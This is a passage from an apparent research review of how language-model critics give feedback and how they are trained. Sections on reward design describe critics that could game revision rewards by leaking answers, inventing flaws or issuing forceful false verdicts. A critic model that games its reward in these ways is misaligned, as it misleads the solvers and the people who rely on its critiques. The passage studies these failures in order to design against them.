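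The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write flawed versions of these critiques. One original read "the man is wearing black, not white". The inaccurate version changed black to blue, and the non-constructive version said only that he was not wearing white. The incomplete version left out a correction. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on each set and tested it on three tasks.

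| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Recognising the better caption | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Original, before a second person checked them | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Correction made wrong | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro from the video | 12.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 |

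The scores for captions and critiques measure how much the wording overlaps with a reference text, on a scale of 0 to 100. The middle column gives the percentage of correct choices, and random guessing would score 50%.

Inaccuracy did the most harm on all three tasks. A model trained on captions without critiques or preference labels scored 12.0 for captions, so the inaccurate critiques added almost nothing on that task. The ranking of the three kinds of damage is only rough, because deleting a whole correction and changing one word in it don't alter a critique by the same amount.

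Captioning is not a reasoning task. Anyone can check the colour of a shirt by looking at the video, and correcting it usually leaves the rest of the caption intact, whereas changing step 3 of the count also changes step 4. A model that misread the shirt as white cannot deduce from "not white" that it is black, but a solver told about the double counting can work out the 16 itself, so removing suggestions may do less harm in mathematics. The scores also describe models trained on the critiques, and critiques might affect a single revision differently.

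### Feedback written with the right answer at hand

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an early comparison of models' own feedback with human feedback on reasoning problems. Its objective correction score is the percentage of revised solutions to mathematics and coding problems that reach the right answer or pass the tests. InternLM2-20B, an open model, scored 10.33% with its own feedback and 50.50% with human feedback. The older Llama2-70B scored 5.33% with its own feedback and 42.34% with human feedback.

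The models' average pass rate on the benchmark was 43.7 per cent with human feedback, 14.4 per cent with no feedback and 13.0 per cent with self-critique. These models could use good feedback but could not produce it. Tyen and colleagues had similarly found that models could use the location of an error but could not find it themselves.

However, GPT-4-turbo drafted the "human" feedback with access to the correct answers, and people then reviewed and edited the drafts. Feedback written this way can easily reveal the answer, so the 40-point gap may overstate how well InternLM2-20B used the explanations.

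Complex errors, such as faulty logic, are difficult to correct even when they are easy to point out. Lan and colleagues sorted flawed solutions by quality, and the middle group had the largest share of errors that annotators called complex. It also had the lowest pass rate after human feedback, 40.6 per cent compared with about 45 per cent for the better and worse groups.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave the critic the right answer but tried to keep it from the solver:

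1. The solver answers the problem.
2. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini reads the problem, all attempts so far, the right answer and, where one exists, a full worked solution. It then explains which step is wrong or how to proceed, under instructions not to reveal the answer.
3. A filter replaces the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appears in the feedback. For long multiplication it also masks the partial products, since the solver would otherwise only have to add them up.
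4. The solver reads its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

The loop stops at the first right answer, as in the experiments that Huang, Chen and colleagues criticised. This is reasonable here because the question is whether a solver can use good feedback, rather than whether the loop would work without an answer key.

The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Their accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a ceiling, the accuracy of an ideal solver that made full use of the feedback it received. Poor feedback lowers this ceiling. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15 to 25 per cent below it on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 3 to 8 per cent below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.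 The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems.

Llama-4-Maverick scored much higher with detailed feedback than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. It reached 73.3 per cent rather than 46.6 on AIME, and 96.5 per cent rather than 85.9 on GPQA.

Maverick's score of 85.9 per cent on GPQA after up to ten rounds is perhaps the clearest evidence that solvers fail to use what they are told. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right by its fourth attempt, even without any explanation. Jiang and colleagues noticed that solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options on the multiple-choice tests.

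The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify why the two Claude versions left problems unsolved. Depending on the test, it attributed 63 to 100 per cent of the failures to "feedback resistance" and most of the rest to poor feedback. On a sample, its labels matched human labels 96 per cent of the time.

"Resistance" suggests a solver that rejects good advice, but the category also includes solvers that misunderstood the feedback or lacked the skill to follow it. On multiplication in an unfamiliar number system, no solver passed 20 per cent after ten rounds, which looks more like inability. In one of the paper's examples of resistance, a Llama model answered that wheat began the Green Revolution, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The feedback told it to review the historical timeline but offered no fact against wheat, and the solver gave the same answer again.

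Jiang and colleagues tested four explanations for the plateau:

- Overconfidence: the probability that the solver assigned to the words of its first answer did not predict its accuracy after feedback.
- Familiarity: solvers were not consistently better or worse at correcting answers about well-known people and things, judged by Wikipedia page views.
- Complexity: the number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little to do with it.
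- Unusually difficult questions: different models got stuck on different ones.

None of these accounts for the plateau, and its cause remains unknown.

The researchers also tried two remedies. First, they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, a little in each round. This barely helped, because the solver produced new answers but seldom the right one. Second, they generated 25 answers at the higher temperature, discarded those that had already failed, and chose at random from the rest. This improved accuracy on all kinds of test, though not up to the ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, some of that gain comes from simple elimination. The method also requires certainty that the earlier answers were wrong.

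Jiang and colleagues suggest training solvers to respond to feedback but did not try it. Solvers should follow feedback more often only if the critic is reliable. Tanveer's solver ignored the critic and kept most of the correct answers that the critic had wrongly rejected. *Feedback Friction* cannot measure the benefit of ignoring mistaken criticism because its solvers received feedback only on wrong answers.

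### Planted errors and real complaints

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It compares revision after a short user comment with direct revision on both synthetic and natural data, using Gemini 3 Flash as a large solver and Qwen3-8B as a small one.

The synthetic data consisted of answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, with errors planted one at a time. Each error swapped a cause with its effect, deleted a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. A model then wrote three comments in the style of a hurried user. One stated the fix, one named the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that the solver fixed, as judged by a stronger model that had seen the fix.

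| Comment | Large solver | Small solver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Only says the answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Names the problem | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| States the fix | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The paper's main text gives different figures for the small solver, 42.7 per cent without feedback and 77.9 per cent with the fix, but the gain is similar. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample of 400 cases.

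More informative comments helped both solvers more. Comments that only named the problem gave the small solver about half the gain it got from full comments. Even when a comment spelled out the fix, the small solver failed to make it one time in five.

These results are compatible with *Feedback Friction*. A comment such as "other way around, X causes Y" gives the solver the correction, and the solver only has to edit one sentence in an otherwise good answer. *Feedback Friction* masked the answer, and its solvers often had to rebuild a whole argument. It also reported on the problems left after ten rounds, when the easier ones were already solved.

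For the natural data, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and left out those that expressed only a personal preference. The large solver addressed the user's complaint 70 per cent of the time without seeing it and 89 per cent after reading it. For the small solver, the figures were 26 and 53 per cent.

These numbers are much less certain than those from synthetic data. The automatic judge agreed closely with human annotators on the synthetic data (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only weakly on the natural data (0.24). Some complaints also contain too little information to tell whether the revision is right. And a revision counts as successful if it addresses the complaint, so a solver that wasn't given the complaint succeeds only if it happens to fix what the user disliked.

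The study also found that researchers could overlook the value of feedback if they relied on a judge that didn't know about the planted error. When such a judge compared two of the large solver's revisions of the same answer, it chose the one made without feedback 37.8 per cent of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2 per cent. In 205 of the synthetic cases, only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, but the judge chose it just 54.6 per cent of the time. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, which may have appealed to the judge. The judge, which was similar in ability to the large solver, also seems to have had trouble noticing errors that the solver could not find unaided.

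### The effect of saying "you were wrong"

A critique usually comes with a verdict, which may influence the solver whatever the critique contains. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tested this on yes-or-no questions about whether a scenario supports a causal claim. They measured damage, which they call false flips.

When asked "Are you sure this is correct?" about 20 of its right answers, GPT-5.2 changed four (20 per cent). Several weaker models, asked the same about 20 of theirs, changed none. With 20 cases per model, this is a very rough measurement. GPT-5.2's true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 6 and 44 per cent, and a split of four to none between two models would arise by chance about one time in ten.

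Asking GPT-5.2 whether it was sure would lower its accuracy even if the false-flip rate were at the low end of that range. The model answered 96.3 per cent of the questions correctly at first, and it corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers when asked. Asking about every answer would therefore gain about 0.9 percentage points from corrections. It would lose about 19 points if the model changed 20 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more than 5 points if it changed 6 per cent.

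"Are you sure?" expresses doubt without saying that the answer is wrong. Chang and Geng separately tested the effect of saying so, using GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 with about 49 right answers per condition. When the prompt stated that the earlier evaluation was incorrect, the solvers abandoned between 10 and 31 per cent of their right answers. They abandoned none when they received a critique of their causal reasoning without that statement, from a critic that had no access to the right answer. The false verdict, rather than the criticism, seems to have led the solvers to abandon right answers.

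The critic's verdict on the answer also accounts for some of the benefit. In the paper's main experiment, critiques that included the verdict corrected 90.5 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers. In a later test, critiques without it corrected 55.9 per cent, though the critiques also differed in other ways. Since these are yes-or-no questions, a solver that accepts the verdict can correct a wrong answer just by switching to the other one, so a high correction rate may reflect acceptance of the verdict more than understanding of the critique.

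GPT-5.2 corrected 69.9 per cent of 369 wrong answers after receiving critiques about causal reasoning, compared with 74.5 per cent after critiques of the same length and style but with no causal content. For the older GPT-4 Turbo, causal content raised the correction rate by about 6 percentage points. The rates also vary a lot between runs. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31 per cent of 170 wrong answers in one experiment and 53 per cent of the same answers in another.

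Results may differ for problems with many possible answers, because a solver told that its answer is wrong still has to find a better one. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' synthetic data, where every answer contained an error, telling the solver only that it was wrong helped on average. The exception was errors that swapped cause and effect. The large solver fixed 79.6 per cent of these after being told it was wrong and 84.8 per cent with no comment, a difference of roughly five answers in about 100 cases.

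## How critics are trained to give useful feedback

Most of the critics described so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. To train a better one, developers need a way to tell good critiques from bad ones that they can apply many thousands of times. Researchers have used four kinds of training signal:

- written examples, which the critic learns to imitate
- reference solutions, which help a model write better examples
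- success of the revision, which rewards a critique if the solver then reaches the right answer
- human critiques, which show what a good critique should mention

### Written examples

Solvers make plenty of mistakes, but nobody records where. AutoMathCritique, the procedure behind the 2024 training set of Xi and colleagues, gets around this by producing flawed solutions in three ways:

1. The solver, Llama3-8B, answers a problem repeatedly until it gets a wrong answer. The location of the mistake is unknown.
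2. The solver writes a right solution, then continues again from a chosen step with more randomness until the answer comes out wrong. The mistake must lie after the point where the two versions part.
3. The solver inserts a particular type of mistake into a right solution and reasons on from there. Both the location and the nature of the mistake are known.

For the counting problem, the third method could tell the solver to forget the overlap in step 3, which gives 83 and then 17.

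GPT-4o then wrote the critiques. For flawed answers, Xi and colleagues gave it a reference solution and any known details of the mistake. For correct solutions, they gave it no help and kept its critique only if it marked every step as correct. The 76,321 examples cover about 15,000 problems, half from school arithmetic and half from competition mathematics.

The filter described earlier, which requires more than 30 per cent of ten revisions (at least four) to be right, works best on hard problems. If the solver fixes its mistake 10 per cent of the time without help, a useless critique passes the filter about 1 per cent of the time. A looser filter that accepts a single success would keep 65 per cent of such critiques. But if the solver fixes its mistake half the time without help, even the stricter filter keeps 83 per cent of useless critiques. Human checks of five samples of 100 examples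 found that only 1.2 per cent were of low quality, so GPT-4o's hints were probably responsible for much of this quality.

A critic trained this way can inherit the mistakes and habits of the model that wrote the examples. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, to write the examples and changed what they contain. A first model reads a question and an answer and writes a rubric for that answer, with items such as whether the count allows for numbers divisible by both 2 and 3. A second model takes one rubric item and writes a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggestion and a revised answer. The second model learned from 1.18 million examples. Du and colleagues kept an example only if models from two other companies gave the same score as GPT-5.

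The questions came from five reasoning datasets, mostly mathematics. GPT-5 judged 73.17 per cent of the revised answers better than the originals on the relevant rubric item and 6.72 per cent worse. The untrained base model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved 69.49 per cent and worsened 10.76 per cent. An untrained model from the same family with 32 billion parameters worsened 4.32 per cent, fewer than the trained model.

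The gains are modest, and GPT-5 also wrote the training examples. An answer can become clearer and still be wrong, so the results don't show how many more answers became correct.

In a comparison on a smaller model, 73.54 per cent of revised answers were better when the training examples included both reasons and suggestions. Leaving out the reasons lowered this to 60.48 per cent, and leaving out the suggestions lowered it to 61.57 per cent. A version trained only to write the revised answer reached 62.35 per cent, so neither reasons nor suggestions helped without the other.

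### Reference solutions

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, trained a critic without a stronger model to imitate. Their method, SCRIT, has Qwen2.5-72B write critiques with a reference solution in front of it and then learn to write them without one:

1. Seven models solve mathematics problems. SCRIT keeps the problems with at least one right and one wrong solution.
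2. Qwen2.5-72B reads a right solution and notes its key ideas and likely pitfalls.
3. It criticises another solution step by step, stops at the first error and writes a corrected solution.
4. In a separate request, it checks the correction. SCRIT discards the critique if the correction fails.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the remaining critiques from the problem and the criticised solution alone.

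In the counting problem, a reference solution that subtracts 16 would point the model straight to the overlap. Without such help, the model often approved wrong solutions. But the model can also use a reference as a shortcut, by approving all four steps and then objecting that the answer should be 33. The check in step 4 is meant to remove critiques like this. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 examples, leaving out this check lowered the score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2, about where the model had been before training.

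About half of the 665,000 critiques passed the check. The pass rate was 91.8 per cent for school arithmetic but 27.1 per cent for olympiad problems, so the method produces the fewest examples for the problems critics find hardest. The final training set had 170,000 examples. The table compares o1-mini, a stronger critic at the time, with the model before and after training.

| Test | Before | After | o1-mini |
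|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting wrong solutions (%) | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Correcting a mix of right and wrong solutions (%) | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| Correcting Qwen2.5-72B's own solutions (%) | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| Locating the first error (F1) | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

The first three rows come from RealCritic, the closed-loop test in which the critic itself writes the correction. SCRIT's training examples include corrected solutions, so part of the gain may come from better problem-solving. The last row is stronger evidence of better criticism, although that test also requires a valid correction.

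Self-critique improves by only 1.2 points, to 62.9 per cent, which may not be enough to make it worthwhile. In the original RealCritic results, the model answered 64.0 per cent of these problems correctly before any critique, though scores vary a little between the two papers.

Tang and colleagues also compared sources of training examples, using the same problems. The untrained model averaged 53.0 across the three correction tests. Training on critiques written with a reference raised this average to 58.3, and critiques written without one raised it to 55.1. Training on errors that the model itself had planted lowered it to 49.0, apparently because those errors were repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. This is a reason to be wary of errors planted by models, but not necessarily of those planted by people, such as the bugs used to train OpenAI's CriticGPT.

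### Success of the revision

Written examples show the critic what to say, but they do not show it what a solver will manage to use. Reinforcement learning can reward this directly. In its simplest form, the reward for a critique c is:

reward = correct(y′), where y′ = π_θ(x, y, c)

Here correct(y′) is 1 if the solver's revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training updates the critic but not the solver.

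Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward for programming problems, where a set of tests decides whether a program is right. Solver and critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model. The training works as follows:

1. The solver writes a program, and the researchers run it on the tests.
2. A model writes a critique with the help of the results. If the program passes, the critique is a short approval. If it fails every test, the critique suggests starting again. If it fails some, the model sees the error message and the failing test.
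3. Fine-tuning teaches the critic to write such critiques without seeing any test results.
4. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, the solver revises the program once for each, and the tests determine the rewards.

Step 4 uses a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each critique with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

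Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of the count that ended in 17, and two of them lead the solver to 33. The average reward is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The two successful critiques get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58, so training makes critiques like the two successful ones more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the group.

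The table gives results for CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, as percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Right after one revision | Repairs | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, fine-tuned | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
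| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained but shown test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning the critic led the model to correct more wrong answers, but it also made the model change equally many more correct answers to wrong ones, so accuracy did not change. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, with about two-thirds of the gain coming from fewer correct answers being made wrong. After this training, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them. Five rounds of critique and revision raised accuracy to 16.24 per cent.

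On CodeContests, the critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger solver that it had not trained with, raising its accuracy from 20.61 to 23.03 per cent after one round and 25.45 after five. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with the untrained Qwen critic (35.36) than with the trained one (33.39). Averaged over three problem sets, GPT-4o's accuracy was only 0.35 points higher after one round with the trained critic than with self-critique. How much the critic helps strong solvers therefore depends heavily on the problems chosen.

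### Three hard cases for the revision reward

A critic can earn this reward by working out the answer itself and revealing it in the feedback, so training could turn the critic into a second solver.

Xie and colleagues' results probably aren't all due to the critic giving away solutions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder could solve only 7.88 per cent of the CodeContests problems by itself, yet after training it helped GPT-4o repair its programs on 4.97 per cent of them. If it had done this by handing over solutions, most of the problems it could solve would have to be ones that GPT-4o had failed. However, the training may also have made it a better programmer. GPT-4o's programs changed more after the trained critic's feedback than after self-critique, which could mean either that the critic was bolder in diagnosing flaws or that it dictated new programs.

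A vague critique can also get the full reward if the solver happens to fix the mistake. This mostly just slows training. Suppose the solver fixes the count 30 per cent of the time after "check your work" and 60 per cent of the time after an explanation of the double counting. If the critic writes one critique of each kind, the explanation gets the higher reward 42 per cent of the time and the vague critique 12 per cent, with ties otherwise, so over many examples training favours the explanation.

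When a critic is rewarded for how much its critique helps a solver, the reward does not penalize false claims that the solver ignores. For example, a critique that explains a double-counting error but also wrongly claims that step 2 should be 34 gets the same reward as one without the false claim, if the solver ignores that claim. The reward therefore does not discourage the critic from inventing such issues, which a human reader would have to check.

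Conversely, if the solver ignores a true critique, the reward is 0, the same as for nonsense. A critic trained with a solver that often ignores justified criticism, as Tanveer's solver sometimes did, will learn to write whatever gets the solver to act. That could be clearer instructions, but it could also be more forceful verdicts, since Chang and Geng found that a verdict alone can make a solver change its answer.

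### A separate reward for the verdict

A critic can also get a higher revision reward by giving a verdict that the evidence available to it suggests is wrong. In Critique-RL, Xi and colleagues tested the three versions below on school arithmetic and found the timid and aggressive critics described earlier.

| Reward | Wrong to right | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
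| Revision is right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Extra weight on repairs | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

For any given first answer, the first two rewards differ only by a constant, so they rank critiques in the same order. Both produced timid critics, while the third reward produced aggressive ones.

A short calculation suggests why. Let p be the probability that the solution is right, s the chance that a rejection repairs a wrong solution, and h the chance that it damages a right one. Assume that the solver keeps its answer if the critic approves. Under the first two rewards, rejecting the solution pays if:

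(1 − p) × s > p × h

With s = 0.2 and h = 0.5, rejection raises the expected reward only if p is below 29 per cent. A critic that thinks a solution is 60 per cent likely to be wrong therefore gets a higher expected reward by approving it. Under the third reward, the penalty for damage is only 0.2, so the right-hand side becomes 0.2 × p × h. Rejection then raises the expected reward whenever p is below 67 per cent, even if the solution is probably right.

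Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages, after fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples. In the first stage, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The solver's revision plays no part. In the second stage, the reward is:

reward = correct(y′) + 0.2 × correct verdict

A penalty in the second stage also keeps the critic close to the version from the first stage, so it doesn't lose what it learned about judging solutions.

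The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as both solver and critic. MATH is competition mathematics, GSM8K is school arithmetic, and AQuA is multiple-choice algebra. The first three columns give the solver's final accuracy.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 | 67.59 |
| Revision reward, as in Xie and colleagues | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 | 71.42 |
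| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 | 85.20 |

On average, the solver scored 9.0 points higher with Critique-RL than without a critic, 7.3 points higher than with the fine-tuned critic, and 3.9 points higher than with the critic trained on revision success alone. The advantage on AQuA was small.

The critic's feedback improved along with its verdicts. When an answer key, rather than the critic's verdict, decided which MATH solutions to revise, accuracy was 63.1 per cent with Critique-RL and 55.7 per cent with the fine-tuned critic. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model on AQuA, 68.2 per cent of verdicts were correct after the first stage. The second stage raised that share to 69.9 per cent with the verdict reward and the penalty, but lowered it to 61.6 per cent without them.

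Xi and colleagues also compared revised answers with fresh attempts, which many studies of critique don't do. On MATH, with the smaller model, a vote among K revised answers beat a vote among 3K fresh solutions, which use about the same number of model calls. This is good evidence that a trained critic can be worth the compute it uses at test time, at least for a weak solver, though the comparison doesn't count the resources used in training.

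The verdict reward solves only some of the hard cases. Here is what different critiques of the wrong answer 17 would earn:

| Critique and result | Revision reward | Second stage of Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the double counting; solver gets 33 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Gives the answer 33; solver copies it | 1 | 1.2 |
| Says only that something is wrong; solver happens to get 33 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Explains the double counting; solver keeps 17 | 0 | 0.2 |
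| Invents a flaw in step 2; solver gets 16 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Approves the solution; solver keeps 17 | 0 | 0 |

A true critique that the solver ignores now earns more reward than a mistaken approval, but no more than an invented flaw. Distinguishing true critiques from invented flaws requires checking whether the issues are real, as DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier does. Neither reward in the table discourages the critic from revealing the answer.

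### Training a critic for a particular solver

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) addresses lucky revisions and ignored critiques by having a judge model, gpt-oss-120B, read the instruction, first draft, critique and revision. The tasks are creative writing and long research reports, which have no answer key. The judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the solver acted on it, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether the revision still follows the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which is the critic's reward.

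The first experiment tested whether a critique is equally useful to every solver. The judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average these hardly improved a given solver's revisions. After reading the same critique, larger solvers improved their drafts much more than smaller solvers did.

The next comparison kept the drafts and the solver, Qwen3-8B, fixed and changed only the feedback. The drafts scored 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks.

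| Feedback | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| None (direct revision) | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

Direct revision, without a critique, would have produced about a third of the best critic's gain. Critiques of a different text are a useful control because they have the right style but the wrong content, and they did worse than no critique. TAIScore has a small lead of 0.67 points over the reward for better revisions, and all these scores come from an automatic evaluator. A judge of this kind could give similar credit for reasoning tasks, but it would have to determine whether a claimed mathematical error is real, which is harder than identifying a dull opening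 paragraph.

Kim and colleagues also trained a critic to suit each of three solvers, then used each critic's feedback to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B gained 2.29 points from the critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B, 2.75 from the one trained with Qwen3-4B, and 3.63 from the one trained with Qwen3-8B itself. They attribute the difference to matching critic and solver. However, the best critic had also trained with the largest solver, so solver size could also explain the difference. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the smaller solvers also learn most from their own critics.

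As a solver improves, its critic's feedback may suit it less well. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the two alternately for three rounds. In each round, they adapted the critic to the current solver, then trained the solver to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts. The solver's writing score rose from 72.33 to 76.72. A single round of training, with the critic first and the same total number of examples, gave a score of 75.96. In a blind comparison of 49 pairs of texts, people preferred the text from the alternating method in 36 pairs and the text from the single round in five.

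*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that act in an environment over several steps. Its critic writes one or two suggestions based on the official score for the attempt, so this version needs a scorer for every task.

Researchers can also train the solver to respond better to critiques, as *ReCrit* (2026) does for science questions. When only a right final answer was rewarded, the gain after critique was just 0.17 points, because 3.72 points of damage nearly cancelled 3.89 points of repairs. Most of the improvement came from rewards that distinguish whether a right answer was kept or damaged and whether a wrong one was repaired or stayed wrong. A solver trained to tell good criticism from bad would be harmed less when a critic reports flaws that don't exist.

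### Human critiques

People can say what a good critique should mention, but their critiques are expensive to collect. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 examples with human critiques to help train a critic on 48,000 more without them. Each example contains two responses to the same request, and the critic compares them in writing and chooses the better one. The examples cover writing and general assistance as well as mathematics and code.

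With only two choices, a critic can often be right for bad reasons. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second system, called MetaCritic, on the human critiques. For each pair of responses, it lists the key points that a good critique should cover. It then marks each one as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in these three groups, the quality score is:

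q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For example, a critique that covers two points correctly, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or about 0.57. A misstatement lowers the score more than an omission does. In reinforcement learning, the critic gets a reward of 0 for choosing the wrong response and 1 plus a multiple of q for choosing the right one, so an accurate critique cannot make up for a wrong choice.

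If the critic chooses the wrong response in every attempt at an example, the rewards are equal and it learns nothing from them. MetaCritic then shows the critic which key points one attempt missed or misstated, but not which response is better, and the critic tries again. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one in the training group.

With this method, critics built on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B chose the better response more often on all seven test sets. The method also did better than earlier ones that reduce each human critique to a single number. These tests measure how well the critic judges responses. No solver revised anything during training, so it is unclear whether the critiques would also lead to better revisions.

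The formula also gives full marks to a critique that correctly covers every point on MetaCritic's list but adds an invented flaw, because only points on the list count.

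## Whether training on critiques improves later reasoning

A critique that turns 17 into 33 fixes one answer. The solver's weights stay the same, and on the next counting problem it may forget the overlap again. Researchers who train solvers on critiques want a lasting change, which calls for a different measurement:

- gain from revision = accuracy after a critique − accuracy of the first answers, with the same weights
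- lasting gain = accuracy on new problems after training − accuracy on those problems before training, with no critic present either time

Reinforcement learning with a plain right-or-wrong reward already improves solvers a great deal, so even a lasting gain doesn't show that critiques helped unless it is larger than the gain from the same training without them.

### What a critique adds to a reward

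In ordinary reinforcement learning, the solution that ends in 17 gets a reward of 0. That reward carries at most one bit of information about four steps of reasoning. The update makes all four steps less likely, including steps 1 and 2, which were right. With GRPO, the solver learns nothing if every answer in the group is 17.

A critique can add that the first two steps are correct, that step 3 counts the multiples of 6 twice, and that 16 must be subtracted from the total. With this help, the solver can write a correct solution that it would rarely have found alone, and training can reinforce that solution. But the extra information has to come from either the critic's knowledge or an answer key. If the critique is wrong, the solver may learn a new mistake.

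Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, looked for problems where the reward had stopped helping. After ordinary GRPO training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29 per cent of its 4,000 training problems. The researchers then asked it to revise the failed answers. When told only that an answer was wrong, the model got 2.1 per cent of its revisions right. Adding the correct answer made no difference (2.0 per cent), which is surprising because the model could have copied it. With a step-by-step critique from GPT-4o, it got 36.5 per cent right.

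The last figure covers only the 60 per cent of failed answers for which GPT-4o produced a usable critique, and these may have been the easier ones. The published example of such a critique also explains the right method and states the final answer, so GPT-4o may have been supplying its own solution as much as diagnosing an error. The results are also for revised answers, so they don't yet show that the solver learned anything.

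### Learning from answers and revisions together

Critique-GRPO puts the revisions into the training itself:

1. The solver writes seven answers to a problem.
2. A critic, usually GPT-4o, criticises each answer.
3. The solver revises each answer with the help of its critique.
4. One revision, preferably a right one, joins the seven answers to form a group of eight.
5. The update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

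Suppose all seven answers to the counting problem are 17 and the chosen revision gives the correct answer, 33. The average reward is 1/8. The revision's reward is 7/8 above that average and each first answer's is 1/8 below, so the solver learns from a problem that would otherwise have provided no training signal. Including more revisions per group made training unstable.

The solver wrote the revision using a critique, so some words in it may be very unlikely when the solver has only the problem. A standard update would give these words little weight, although they may be the ones that matter, such as "but 16 of these are multiples of 6". Critique-GRPO therefore replaces a word's probability p with p / (p + 0.1), which raises 0.01 to 0.09 but leaves 0.9 unchanged.

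The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on eight tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge, taken without a critic. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that removes some sources of bias from the update.

| Solver | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Critique-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 32.04 | 41.18 | 42.66 | 47.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.23 | 63.75 | 64.46 | 68.26 |
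| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base | 29.46 | – | – | 51.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.52 | 24.79 | – | 29.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.68 | 73.68 | – | 77.60 |

These results come from the latest version of the paper, which appeared at ICML 2026 as *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. Its abstract reports gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points on Qwen models, while the abstract of the first version, from 2025, reported about 4.5 and 5 points. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly, because the newer ones compare Critique-GRPO with the models before any reinforcement learning, and the older ones compare it with other training methods. One of the two main models also changed, from Qwen3-8B-Base to Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length before answering.

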